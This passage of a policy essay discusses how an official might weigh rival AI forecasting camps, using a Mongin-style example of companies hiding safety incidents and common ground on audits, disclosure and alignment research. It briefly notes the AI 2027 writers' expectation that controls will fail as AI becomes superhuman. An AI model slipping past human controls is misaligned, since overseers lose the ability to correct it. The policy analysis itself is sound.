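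She can guard against this by using a single utility scale to judge every camp's forecasts. If a fully specified policy still has the higher expected utility under every camp's prior, it also ranks higher under any weighted average of those priors, the smooth model and the maxmin rule. But this result covers only the futures the camps have described. In a future that combines parts of their accounts, the danger might be real and legislators might treat disclosure as an excuse to do nothing else.

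Shared beliefs can also mislead. Mongin's example uses coloured balls, but it can be adapted to AI companies. Suppose dangerous incidents are rare, and two companies have each had one and kept it secret. Each assumes that the other has probably had none, so both tell the official that the industry has most likely had exactly one incident. If she knows that a company would say this only after an incident of its own, she should conclude that there have been two. The companies would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, which is an argument for sharing information before counting votes.

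Opposed AI camps have found policies they all support. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers, calls for companies to disclose their safety measures, for independent audits during and after training, for stronger whistleblower protection, and for governments to hire people who understand AI. The writers also agree that AI should not control critical systems today and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

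Both sides want more alignment research, but their reasons differ most here. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful alongside other means of control. The *AI 2027* writers think it essential for strong AGI, because they expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. The two groups would probably disagree about how much money a government should move from other safeguards to alignment.

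The agreement on transparency is more robust than the one about Mongin's bridge, because both groups want problems to come to light and disclosure could help whether AI progress is fast or slow. It weakens when someone has to decide how to respond to an alarming audit. In Knight Columbia's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they oppose licensing and restrictions on models that anyone can download. Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* writers, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. An audit law that let the government halt a training run would therefore divide people who support audits in general.

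Agreement on broad goals hides even more disagreement. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need to keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and that rival powers need a stable security arrangement while they work out how to do that. Few people in any camp would object to either goal, but the camps have very different ideas about how to achieve them.

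An official could test an agreement by asking each camp whether it would still support the policy if the other camp's prediction about its effects came true. Narayanan and Kapoor might stop supporting compulsory audits if the audits were likely to lead to licensing. *AI 2027* might still support audits that led to nothing more, since they would show what the companies were building. Support that holds under either prediction is a better basis for a law, though it may not be enough to pass one. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the US federal government has yet to take concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both sides want.
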